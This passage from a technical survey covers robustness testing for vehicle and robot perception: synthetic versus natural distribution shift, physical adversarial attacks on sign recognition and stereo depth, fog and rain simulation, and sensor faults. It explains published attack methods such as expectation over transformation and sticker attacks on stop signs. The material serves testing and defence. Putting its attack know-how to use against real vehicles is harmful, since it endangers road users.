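Scores on synthetic tests predicted very little about effective robustness on natural test sets. Excluding ordinary models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24. For robustness to PGD attacks, it was −0.05. Results on the other natural test sets were similar. Training on much more varied data helped most often, but the best such model on ImageNetV2 only reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model, trained on 300 million images, showed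 no improvement.

Video frames were a partial exception. Adversarially trained models were steadier across similar frames than their accuracy would suggest, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one of the two video sets. But adversarial training also made them less accurate overall. On the same frames, ResNet-50 models scored 8.5 points lower on average with adversarial training than without it, so a user would have been better off without it.

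These correlations show that an average over many synthetic changes is a poor general measure of how well a model will perform on new photographs. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and blur, correlated more strongly than the average with results on newly collected photographs, but training on those two effects did not make models substantially more robust to such photographs. The correlations do not show whether simulated fog predicts performance in real fog, because ImageNetV2 is not a weather test.

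Taori and colleagues compared their work with two related studies published at about the same time. Djolonga and colleagues tested 40 models on the same natural changes and reached similar conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on synthetic changes did help with a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. In Taori and colleagues' analysis of that collection, models trained on heavily distorted images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its undefended counterpart. Hardening against synthetic changes can therefore help with some natural ones, but a developer has to test on natural images to find out which.

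## Adversarial tests with physical objects

A change of eight levels per pixel may fool a sign reader when the image is supplied as a file, but have no effect once the altered sign is printed and put up beside a road. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "physically realizable" for attacks that remain effective after capture by a camera or other sensor. Engineers testing for such attacks must find out which changes survive capture, and then whether those changes make the whole car or robot fail.

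### How small changes get lost

A stop sign that spans 150 pixels at 10 metres spans only 30 pixels at 50 metres. A search on the larger image might raise or lower every pixel by eight levels, in a pattern as fine and irregular as noise. At 50 metres, each camera pixel covers a block of 5 by 5 pattern pixels and records roughly their average. The changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 8/√25, or 1.6 levels, which can easily be smaller than the camera's own noise. Coarser patterns weaken less with distance, but people can see them more easily.

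Viewing the sign from the side makes the pattern look narrower, and a slightly unfocused lens blurs it. JPEG compression then discards much of the fine variation between neighbouring pixels, because people hardly notice such detail. Low sun or shade can change the brightness of the whole sign by far more than eight levels.

Before any of this happens, printing alters the colours, because a printer can't produce every colour that a screen can and gets many others slightly wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) simulated a colour 3D printer and allowed for colour errors of up to 0.15 in either direction on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That is about 38 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, nearly five times the usual limit on pixel changes in a digital attack.

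An attacker in the physical world also controls less of the image. A digital attack on a road sign usually also alters the background, such as trees and sky, whereas a sticker alters only the sign, and the background changes as the car moves. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) add in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that some digital changes are too faint for a camera to register.

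### Searching for changes that survive

Testers deal with these losses by simulating them during the search. Projected gradient descent, in its usual form, looks for a change that works on one image. Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, looks for a change that works on average over many simulated views of the same object. It searches for the altered design x' that maximises

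E(t ~ T) [ log P(y* | t(x')) − λ · d(t(x'), t(x)) ].

Here x is the original design, such as the colours on a sign, and t simulates photographing it at a particular distance and angle, with particular lighting, printing error and camera noise. The tester draws t from the distribution T, and E(t ~ T) is the average over these draws. P(y* | t(x')) is the probability that the network assigns to y*, a wrong label chosen by the tester. The function d measures how different the original and the altered design x' look under t, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises this difference.

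The logarithm steers the search towards changes that work from every viewing angle. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 from the front but only 0.01 from the left and from the right, while pattern B gives it 0.6 from all three. The average logarithm is −3.07 for A and −0.51 for B, so the search selects B.

The formula averages one network's results over views of one object, so a high score shows nothing about other networks or about conditions the tester left out of T. Athalye and colleagues included any rotation of the object and lighting from half to double the normal brightness, but only a narrow range of camera distances and no rain. They also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change, and that no change works if the range is too wide. A search can therefore fail because the tester asked for one pattern to work in too many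 conditions.

### The dispute of 2017

Early experimenters had printed altered images, photographed them from close up and found that they still fooled a network. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles. If an alteration works at only some of them and the network still recognizes the stop sign in most frames, a car that relies on the majority of frames will stop.

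In one study, researchers attacked YOLO, a network that locates and names objects in a scene. They altered 100 cropped photographs of stop signs with each of three digital attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints. From half a metre away, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack similar to projected gradient descent. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers also fixed larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest.

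The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because the detector missed 72% of the ordinary signs at that distance, leaving few detections for the attack to prevent. Greater distance also didn't always weaken the attacks. Lu and colleagues designed further alterations against a sign classifier, which only has to name signs already cropped out of the picture, and then tested the prints on YOLO. One of these attacks was stronger farther away. YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs at half a metre and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered ones. Most importantly, the three attacks were designed without accounting for distance or angle, so the experiment couldn't show whether an attack designed for many viewpoints would fail, a question Lu and colleagues left open.

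Athalye and colleagues first used expectation over transformation on 200 combinations of a simulated object and a wrong label. The classifier gave the chosen wrong label to 83.4% of the simulated views on average. They then 3D-printed two objects, one of them a turtle, and took 100 photographs of each while moving around it.

| Printed object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
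|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, altered to look like a rifle to the network | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, altered to look like an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the failures came from the altered colours. The turtle showed that one object can fool a network from most directions under varied lighting. But Athalye and colleagues had full access to the network, used small objects, and did not test them from a moving vehicle. Two objects are also too few to show how often the method works after printing.

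Eykholt and colleagues came closer to Lu's setting. They altered stop signs to make a classifier label them as speed limit signs, using photographs and simulated views of signs to prepare the alterations. They tested the altered signs at 15 fixed combinations of distance and angle, and then from a moving car. They counted an altered image as a successful attack only if the classifier had labeled the corresponding unaltered sign correctly, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes didn't inflate the success rate.

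A poster covering the whole sign produced the chosen wrong label at all 15 positions and in every sampled frame of the drive. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign also succeeded at all 15 positions, and in 84.8% of frames from the moving car. Some of these successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the classifier gave the wrong label a score of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. Stickers that imitated graffiti worked at only 10 of the 15 positions.

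Eykholt and colleagues built both of their classifiers, knew every weight in them, and cropped each image to the sign by hand, whereas a real car has to find the sign first. When they cropped the images less carefully, one classifier mislabeled the signs with stickers 90% of the time and gave the label the researchers had chosen 70% of the time. For the other classifier, the rates were 100% and 60%.

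The two sides had therefore tested different kinds of network. In October 2017, Lu's group published a reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), using data that Eykholt's group had shared with them. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the reply showed that the best detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs. But in December, three of the sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that they had made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, although this took large changes to the image. The argument about whether such objects could exist was over within six months, but it took longer to test whether they would work on cars that people drive.

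### Commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from brands popular in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave five functions to attack.

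Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks, including one from Eykholt's group, to try to hide signs from commercial cars. The networks inside these cars are secret, so the team prepared each attack on two academic detectors. On academic models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better. The team tested every combination of attack and detector on five sign-recognition functions, for a total of 30 set-ups. They drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign.

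In 28 of the 30 set-ups the car displayed the sign every time. In the other two it missed the sign every time, so the attacks had an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over to unfamiliar academic models. Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car, and one used the method from Eykholt's group.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was one reason for the low rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still reacted as if the sign were there. A car with such a memory needs to recognise a sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must prevent recognition during the whole approach, while one who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only briefly.

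To estimate the effect, divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let f₁ to fₘ be the attack's success rates in them. If the stretches are independent, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, the first chance is 3.1% and the second is 96.9%. Averaging over the frames would give 50% for both.

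Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to printed signs they had tested outdoors against academic detectors. The method from Eykholt's group hid the stop sign in nearly every frame at distances of 20 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car that remembers signs it has detected was only 6.6%.

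That estimate may understate the risk. The formula counts the attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it, but a car doing 35 miles an hour needs about 17 metres to stop under hard braking. If it first recognises the sign 8 metres away, it will still run through the junction. The stretches also aren't independent, because they share the same sign, light and network. An attack that works in one stretch is therefore more likely to work in the next, and its chance of working in all of them is higher than the formula gives.

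Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks on the real cars. The one model that didn't memorise signs resisted all six attacks against it, and the model that missed the stop sign had a memory. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that the cars' secret networks differ from the academic ones used to prepare the attacks.

Three runs per set-up leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail all three runs about one time in twenty. Wang and colleagues explain that 30 runs per set-up would have taken at least ten hours for each car, during which the light would have changed completely. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate assumes that one car model can represent every car of its brand, and it includes a fifth brand that they didn't test.

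### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing two images taken side by side. The nearer an object is, the more it shifts between them. If the two lenses are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 2,000 × 0.3 / 10 = 60 pixels.

To find the shift, the software takes a pixel x in the left image and looks for the best match in the right one. Let C(x, d) be the mismatch if the shift is d. The software chooses the d with the smallest mismatch. But on a pattern that repeats every s pixels, as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains,

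C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n.

If stripes repeat every 20 pixels, shifts of 40, 60 and 80 pixels match about equally well. These shifts correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres, and the software may pick the wrong distance.

Sara Rampazzi of the University of Florida and her collaborators, including teams at two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the university's September news release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the vehicle ahead to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Unexpected hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. The researchers found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

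The release shows that the effect can occur on a real vehicle but not how often, because it gives no error sizes or failure rates. The team scheduled the full study for a computer security conference in November 2026. They also developed defences that address the cause, including a change to conventional software that helps it recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match.

Repeating a pattern doesn't always cause an error. In one physical test in *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away, and the system estimated 7.1 metres. Spacing the repeats at regular intervals made the patch more effective. *DepthVanish* also reports that repeated textures that worked digitally performed poorly as physical patches. The Florida team, by contrast, found that a small pattern in the right place can be enough to cause an error. The two teams used different patterns,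 so both results can be correct, but a tester can't assume that every striped object will cause an error.

A second camera doesn't necessarily protect the system from a fault in the first. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. In the affected region, the camera reported a solid surface much closer than the real one. The researchers treat scratches as a means of attack, but covers also get scratched by accident.

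### What simulation, laboratory and field tests can miss

These experiments provide three levels of evidence.

| Level | What the tester does | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | Renders an altered object under thousands of chosen conditions | Effects absent from the simulation, such as a printer's true colours or the camera's own processing |
| Laboratory | Photographs a real object from chosen positions | Motion, changing light, and the rest of the vehicle's software |
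| Field | Drives a vehicle or robot towards the object | Rare outcomes, untested weather and speeds, and often the cause of a failure |

Lu and colleagues measured the loss between the first two levels. They printed altered images that had fooled YOLO as files and counted how many no longer did. For the iterative attack, the share was 32% at half a metre and 86% at 1.5 metres. Printing also changed the results for unaltered signs. YOLO detected 11% of the cropped signs as files but 65% as prints at half a metre, probably because the prints stood out against a contrasting background. A simulation can therefore give wrong results for unaltered signs as well as altered ones.

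The result of a laboratory test depends on where the tester puts the camera. The 15 positions in the road-sign study were all within 40 feet (12 metres) of the sign. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so it should have recognised the sign before reaching any of these positions. The drive-by test began about 76 metres away and so included the greater distances, which matter more. Attacks can also succeed more often in the field than in the laboratory. On Eykholt and colleagues' second classifier, the stickers succeeded at 80% of the fixed positions and in 87.5% of frames from the moving car.

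Field tests are also harder to evaluate when the correct answer is unknown. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports tests in which researchers drove a small ground vehicle with stereo cameras towards two patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, collecting about 144 image pairs per test. They had no laser scanner to measure the true distances, so they calculated reference values from the images. Errors in those values would affect the measured success of the attack.

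Percentages from different levels often measure different things. Eykholt and colleagues' 84.8% is a share of video frames, Athalye and colleagues' 82% is a share of photographs, and Wang and colleagues' 6.67% is a share of attempts to hide a sign from a whole car, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how much protection a real car adds.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) identifies a similar problem in research on security cameras. A patterned shirt may hide its wearer from a detector in one frame, but the system may recover the person's identity from the surrounding frames. A shirt that works on ordinary cameras may also fail at night, when many systems add thermal cameras. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore want researchers to report whether an attack persists over time and works on every type of sensor in the system,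 as well as across different cameras and distances.

Researchers also consider whether the object that carries the pattern is realistic. A large printed board is useful for testing, but a guard would probably notice someone carrying one. Clothing is more plausible, and some experimental garments have patterns that take effect only when the wearer heats them. A system could work correctly for many hours with such a garment in view, then fail once the wearer activates the pattern.

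Some researchers already judge attacks on autonomous vehicles by what the whole vehicle does. *A Taxonomy of System Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models* classifies 21 papers that take this approach. Attacks on robots run by language models also need to be judged by what the whole robot does.

### Likely threat or worst case

A successful search shows that a harmful object exists under the conditions the tester chose, but not how likely anyone is to make one. None of the road-sign experiments tried to estimate that likelihood.

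The risk from these attacks depends heavily on what attackers can find out about the network. Eykholt and colleagues assumed full knowledge, arguing that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model by reverse engineering. Seven years later, Wang and colleagues knew of no effective general way to do this for commercial cars. An attacker could more simply remove a stop sign or cover it with a bag, but other people would soon notice a missing sign, while they might ignore stickers that look like graffiti.

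The low average success rate on commercial cars understates the risk from an attacker who prepares. It is the rate for someone who picks a method and a car at random, but an attacker who rents the car first can try several methods and keep the one that works. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car model for their tests, and two of their six altered stop signs fooled the vulnerable car in all three runs. The same signs would probably work on other cars with the same software. On commercial cars, the study tested only attacks that hide real signs, and its formulas suggest that making a car detect a sign that isn't there would be easier.

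The evidence on altered road signs supports conclusions about what can happen in the worst case. Carmakers have good reason to fix a confirmed weakness in a particular model, but they can't use an attack's success rate on a car-park roof to estimate how many crashes to expect.

Rampazzi points out that errors of this kind "can also happen naturally", for example when a camera faces a repeated pattern such as the regular stripes of a fence. A carmaker can measure how common they are by driving past ordinary fences and railings, comparing the stereo estimates with laser measurements, and counting how often the error is large enough to make the car brake.

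## Tests under weather, poor light and hardware faults

Fog, low sun or a misted lens can ruin a camera image without any deliberate attack. Testers reproduce such conditions in fog halls and on test tracks with sprinklers, record them on real roads, or add them to clear images with software. With any of these methods, they must state how severe the conditions were. The five severity levels of ImageNet-C are little help, because a carmaker can't work out from "fog, level 3" how far away its cars can detect a lorry.

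### Metres, millimetres and lux

Fog droplets scatter light, so part of the light from an object never reaches the camera, while the fog adds a pale glow of its own. Koschmieder's law, the standard formula, gives the recorded brightness as

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance, and β is the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly the fog weakens light with distance. The object's contrast against the fog shrinks to a fraction t of its original value.

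Visibility, V, is traditionally the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, which makes β equal to 3.912/V. With a visibility of 50 metres, β is about 0.078 per metre. An object 30 metres away then keeps e^(−0.078 × 30), or about 10%, of its contrast. At 10 metres it keeps 46%, and at 60 metres less than 1%.

The report of a fog test should also give the contrast threshold used to define visibility. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses 5% instead of 2%. Its 50-metre fog has a β of 0.06 and leaves an object at 30 metres with 17% of its contrast. The same fog would have a visibility of 65 metres under the 2% definition.

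Rain is usually measured in millimetres per hour. Labels such as "light" and "heavy" are a poor substitute because their meaning varies, even between two studies from the same vehicle-safety test centre, CARISSMA in Ingolstadt, Germany. Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) call 16 millimetres per hour light rain in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, while *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) classes the same rate as heavy.

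Lux is the unit for light falling on a surface. An overcast day may provide 10,000 lux and a street lamp 10, so a camera under the lamp gets about a thousandth of the light. It can compensate with a longer exposure, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 46 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, which blurs nearby objects. Lighting can also vary widely between night scenes. In Sezgin and colleagues' night tests, the only light in the hall came from the approaching car. Their detector often missed that car, although nearly half of its training images were night scenes. This result doesn't show how the detector would perform on a lit street.

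### Fog halls, sprinklers and recorded weather

The CARISSMA hall can produce fog with a visibility as low as 6 metres. An optical instrument measures the visibility during the test. The hall's users value repeatability more than a perfect match with natural weather. If the fog is the same in two tests, a tester can attribute a change in the results to new software.

Rain is harder to control. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from two European facilities. On CARISSMA's outdoor track, a setting of 10 millimetres per hour produced 8.7 and a setting of 50 produced 31.2. At PAVIN, a French fog and rain hall, a setting of 17 produced 19 and a setting of 175 produced 139. The error varies with the setting, so a tester can't correct it with a single factor.

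Xia and colleagues then measured the rain in another facility at 45 points under three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long, with the control set to "drizzle" throughout. Average rainfall along six parallel paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour, so moving a test car sideways by less than its own length could more than double the rain it drove through.

The drops differed from natural ones too. Natural raindrops generally fall faster the larger they are, but much of the artificial rain consisted of small, slow drops. Drop size and speed affect how much light the rain blocks, even when the rainfall rate is right. If drops have half the usual diameter and fall at half the usual speed, the same rate requires 16 times as many drops in the air, and together they block four times as much light. Xia and colleagues cite another group's lidar experiment in which the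 number of laser points on a target fell as the rain got heavier, then partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 millimetres per hour. Changes in the nozzles may also explain this recovery. A useful test report therefore gives the drop sizes and the rate measured along the car's path. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset of sprinkler rain from CARISSMA's track, includes rain intensity, drop sizes, wind and visibility.

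Recordings from real roads avoid artificial drops, but other conditions change along with the weather. For example, there may be fewer pedestrians to detect in fog. Weather labels also give little information about the state of the lens. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted the 58 drives in K-Radar, a driving dataset with labels such as "fog" and "heavy snow", by what the camera could see. The image was clear in 21 drives, partly blocked in 28 and completely blocked in nine. To test how snow in the air affects a detector, testers have to separate drives with snow only in the air from drives with snow on the lens.

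### Cameras, lidar and radar in the same weather

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. The light has to cross the fog twice, so in the 50-metre fog above, an object at 30 metres returns only about 1% of the light it would return in clear air. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect the pulse, creating false points. Fog hardly affects car radar, because the radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and the droplets are at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across.

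Sezgin and colleagues compared the three types of sensor in one hall. A white compact car drove towards the sensors from 20 metres away, in dry air, in fog with a visibility of about 8 metres, and in rain at 16 and 98 millimetres per hour. The team averaged four drives per condition in their radar and lidar comparisons.

- The lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog.
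- The camera's detector gave the car low scores in daytime fog until it was close.
- The radar detected the car in every condition, but it also picked up raindrops as far as 5 metres away in the lighter rain and 11 metres in the heavier rain.

These tests cover short distances and a single target, but radar also outperformed cameras on recordings from real weather. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compared a camera with two radar systems on fog and snow recordings absent from their training data. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a system misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. The camera scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, and more than 90% of the objects it reported were false. Both radar systems stayed above 0.44.

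Radar did much worse in *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset recorded over about 700 kilometres of winter driving in Beijing. The researchers trained one type of detector separately on lidar and on each of two radars, using data from clear conditions, and scored how well it placed boxes around cars. In real fog, the lidar version scored 37.6 out of 100, and the radar versions scored 9.0 and 2.7. One likely reason is radar's lower resolution. At a distance of 50 metres, the better radar can separate points just over a metre apart (1.25 degrees), while the lidar can separate points 17 centimetres apart (0.2 degrees). A radar can therefore detect that something is ahead in fog without showing exactly where its edges are.

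Adding radar to cameras and lidar may help only slightly. In Panwar and colleagues' simulated 50-metre fog, it raised the system's score from 0.655 to 0.663. The simulated fog did not affect the radar, but the radar faced forwards and covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles within range.

### Software weather against real weather

The simplest software fog blends the whole image evenly with grey, regardless of distance. Suppose this leaves every object with 10% of its contrast, which is correct for a car 30 metres away in fog with 50-metre visibility. In the same fog, a car at 10 metres should keep 46% of its contrast and a car at 60 metres less than 1%, so the software makes the near car far too faint and gives the far car more than ten times too much contrast. A detector may then miss the near car, which it would find in real fog, and find the far car, which it would miss in real fog.

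Better tools use the distance of every pixel, but they have to estimate it. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, found that one method estimated that parts of the sky were only 40 to 50 metres away. They define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, so in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, sky at 45 metres would keep 41% of its contrast. Real fog would hide the sky completely.

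Streaks of rain or snow laid over an image (*Beyond Clear Skies*, 2026) do not match the shape and lighting of the scene. Splashes, reflections on a wet road, drops on the windscreen and the movement of the wipers are also hard to reproduce with simple tools. *RealWeather* (2026) uses a generative model to try to reproduce these effects.

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared weather effects generated by software with their recordings of real weather. The detectors had again been trained only on clear-weather data. The software columns show the range of results across three tools.

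| Condition | Camera, real | Camera, software | Lidar, real | Lidar, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 | 37.6 | 24.4 |

Software fog seems much too easy for the camera, while software weather seems too hard for the lidar. However, the tools altered recordings of other scenes, so the differences don't come from the weather alone. The lidar score of 33.2 recurs for snow, brightness and tunnels, which suggests it is the score on unaltered scans. If so, the detector did better in real snow than in clear weather on the scenes used for the software tests, and the snowy scenes must have been easier in other ways. A fairer comparison would record the same road with the same traffic in clear air and in fog of measured visibility, then add software fog of that visibility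 to the clear recording.

Training experiments provide indirect evidence of how realistic simulated fog is. In *FogDrive*, a camera detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 in clear air and 0.561, 0.459 and 0.272 at visibilities of 165, 100 and 50 metres. Training on the simulated 50-metre fog raised the last score to 0.647, close to the score in clear air. Mohamed and Huang instead tested on real fog, using 1,140 images and detectors trained on up to 270,000 images with software fog. These detectors scored 0.063 and 0.059, no better than the 0.065 of one trained on clear images. All three scores are very low, partly because the real images came from a different part of the world, and this may have hidden some benefit of training on fog. Still, a carmaker that trains and tests a detector on fog from the same software could easily overestimate how well it will cope with real fog.

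Other generated weather has transferred better. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) combined a driving simulator with image-generating networks to train a system that labels every pixel in an image. The system scored 78.57% on real images of bad conditions, beating its baseline, without training on any real images of that kind.

Simulated weather that looks more realistic to people isn't necessarily more useful for training detectors. In a comparison by Mohamed and Huang, 22 participants chose the new simulated fog as more realistic than fog from an older method 93% of the time. But detectors pre-trained on the new fog did no better on real fog than those pre-trained on the old. AI judges have a similar weakness. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), they accepted 92.5% of the snow images from the best editing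 tools and 91.7% of real snow images.

### Faults in sensors and computers

A camera and a lidar can both work correctly and still give different positions for the same pedestrian. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree, its points shift by 87 centimetres at 50 metres, enough to put a pedestrian's points on the wall behind in the camera image. Testers can reproduce this fault by loosening a mount and measuring the angle, or by rotating the recorded points in software.

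Simulating a hardware fault in software can give misleading results. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests, a detector that used only lidar scored 40.2 on real recordings from bumpy roads but at most 6.8 under simulated misalignment. Misalignment with a camera can't explain the low scores, because the detector didn't use one. The simulation tools may have moved the lidar points away from the boxes used for scoring, which would make even correct detections count as errors.

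The blur from vibration depends on how far the camera turns during the exposure. For the camera in the earlier examples, a turn of 0.1 degrees smears every point across 3.5 pixels. That is more than a tenth of the width of a stop sign 50 metres away, so the lettering may disappear. Laboratories reproduce vibration on a shaking table and state its frequency and acceleration. Heat makes a sensor produce more false signal, so laboratories test it in climate chambers. In many silicon sensors this signal roughly doubles with every 8 degrees, so warming from 25 to 65°C would multiply it by about 32. A software test that adds noise should use levels measured on the hot sensor, because an arbitrary level doesn't correspond to a particular temperature.

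Complete failures are easier to produce. A tester can unplug a camera, delete rows of pixels or repeat an old image. The repeated image may be the most dangerous because it looks normal. At 50 kilometres an hour, an image that is one second old shows the view from 14 metres back. A frozen camera would still pass a basic stability test, as would the program that always outputs "stop". Testers should therefore confirm that the car checks when each image was taken.

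The onboard computer can also change a result. Engineers often train a network with 32-bit numbers and then convert it to 8-bit numbers to make it faster. Eight bits allow only 256 levels, so if they cover scores from −10 to 10, neighbouring levels are 0.078 apart. Scores of 4.31 for "50" and 4.29 for "60" then round to the same level, and the label depends on how the program breaks ties. The order of additions can also change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the small numbers first.

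ISO's draft requires tests of converted networks to account for both the arithmetic of each operation and any reordering of operations. It makes sense to include bad weather in these tests because fog can bring the network's two highest scores closer together. A conversion that changes almost no labels on clear images may therefore change more on foggy ones.

### Several disturbances at once

Bad conditions often occur together, as when rain falls at night on a dirty windscreen. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) was an early test plan that accounted for this and combined natural disturbances with hostile ones. It tested two networks on 12,630 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The natural disturbances included noise, rotation and changes in brightness, and the hostile ones included small pixel changes. Stickers fell between the two, since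 people put them on signs without meaning to fool a car. The robustness score was the share of images that a network labelled correctly under every tested version of a change.

The networks were 99.0% and 97.4% accurate on ordinary images, and both scored at least 93.9% for noise, rotation and uniform changes in brightness. They did worse when some parts of the image became brighter and others darker, as happens when a sign is partly in shade, and very badly with stickers. When every pixel could change slightly, the less accurate network withstood the changes on about half of the images and the more accurate one on almost none.

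Combining two harmless-looking changes revealed new failures. One network scored 94.7% when the sign was shifted and 93.0% when it was resized, but 85.5% when both happened. At least 87.7% of the images must have passed both single tests, so at least 2.2% failed only when the changes were combined. The changes were digital and the networks were research models, so these percentages don't apply to cars on the road.

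In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to fog, darkness, rain and snow, again added by software. They ran three vehicle detectors on 7,481 road images and required an F1 score of at least 0.65.

| Detector | F1 in clear conditions | F1 in fog and darkness | Settings passed, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
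| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

The second column of scores is for a combination of half-strength fog and full-strength darkness. The detector that performs best in clear conditions is the only one that fails at this combination, although it passes the most settings overall. A buyer who expects to drive mainly in foggy darkness might therefore choose a different detector from a buyer who wants to cover the widest range of conditions. The fog setting corresponds to visibility of about 130 metres by the 2% definition, but "full-strength darkness" is hard to match to a light-meter reading.

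Even three disturbances at nine levels each give 729 combinations, which is a lot to test. At each step, Li and colleagues' method picks the test that should settle the most uncertain outcomes. On average, it needed 69 tests to map where a detector passed and failed. The map has to be redone for each detector, because using another detector's map raised the share of wrong predictions from about 1% to 34.5%.

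### Noticing that the sensors can't see

A car doesn't have to recognise everything in thick fog if it detects the problem in time and slows down, stops or prompts the driver to take over. But the detector's confidence score isn't a reliable warning. Li and colleagues show a night scene in which a detector labels a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999. A missed vehicle is worse, because the detector reports no object and therefore no confidence score.

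Sezgin and colleagues built a separate monitor that rates each sensor as good, moderate or poor, using features such as image sharpness, lidar point density and the pattern of radar echoes near the car. They developed its rules by comparing these features with how well each sensor had detected the test car. Relying on a single feature could have produced wrong ratings. For example, contrast across the whole image was highest in daytime fog, even though the car was hard to detect.

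The monitor's rating becomes useful once it limits the car's speed. Suppose a detector needs an object to keep 10% of its contrast. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, its range is then about 30 metres. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop from v metres per second. It can therefore stop within 30 metres from 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour. If the visibility halves, the range falls to 15 metres and the safe speed to 36 kilometres an hour.

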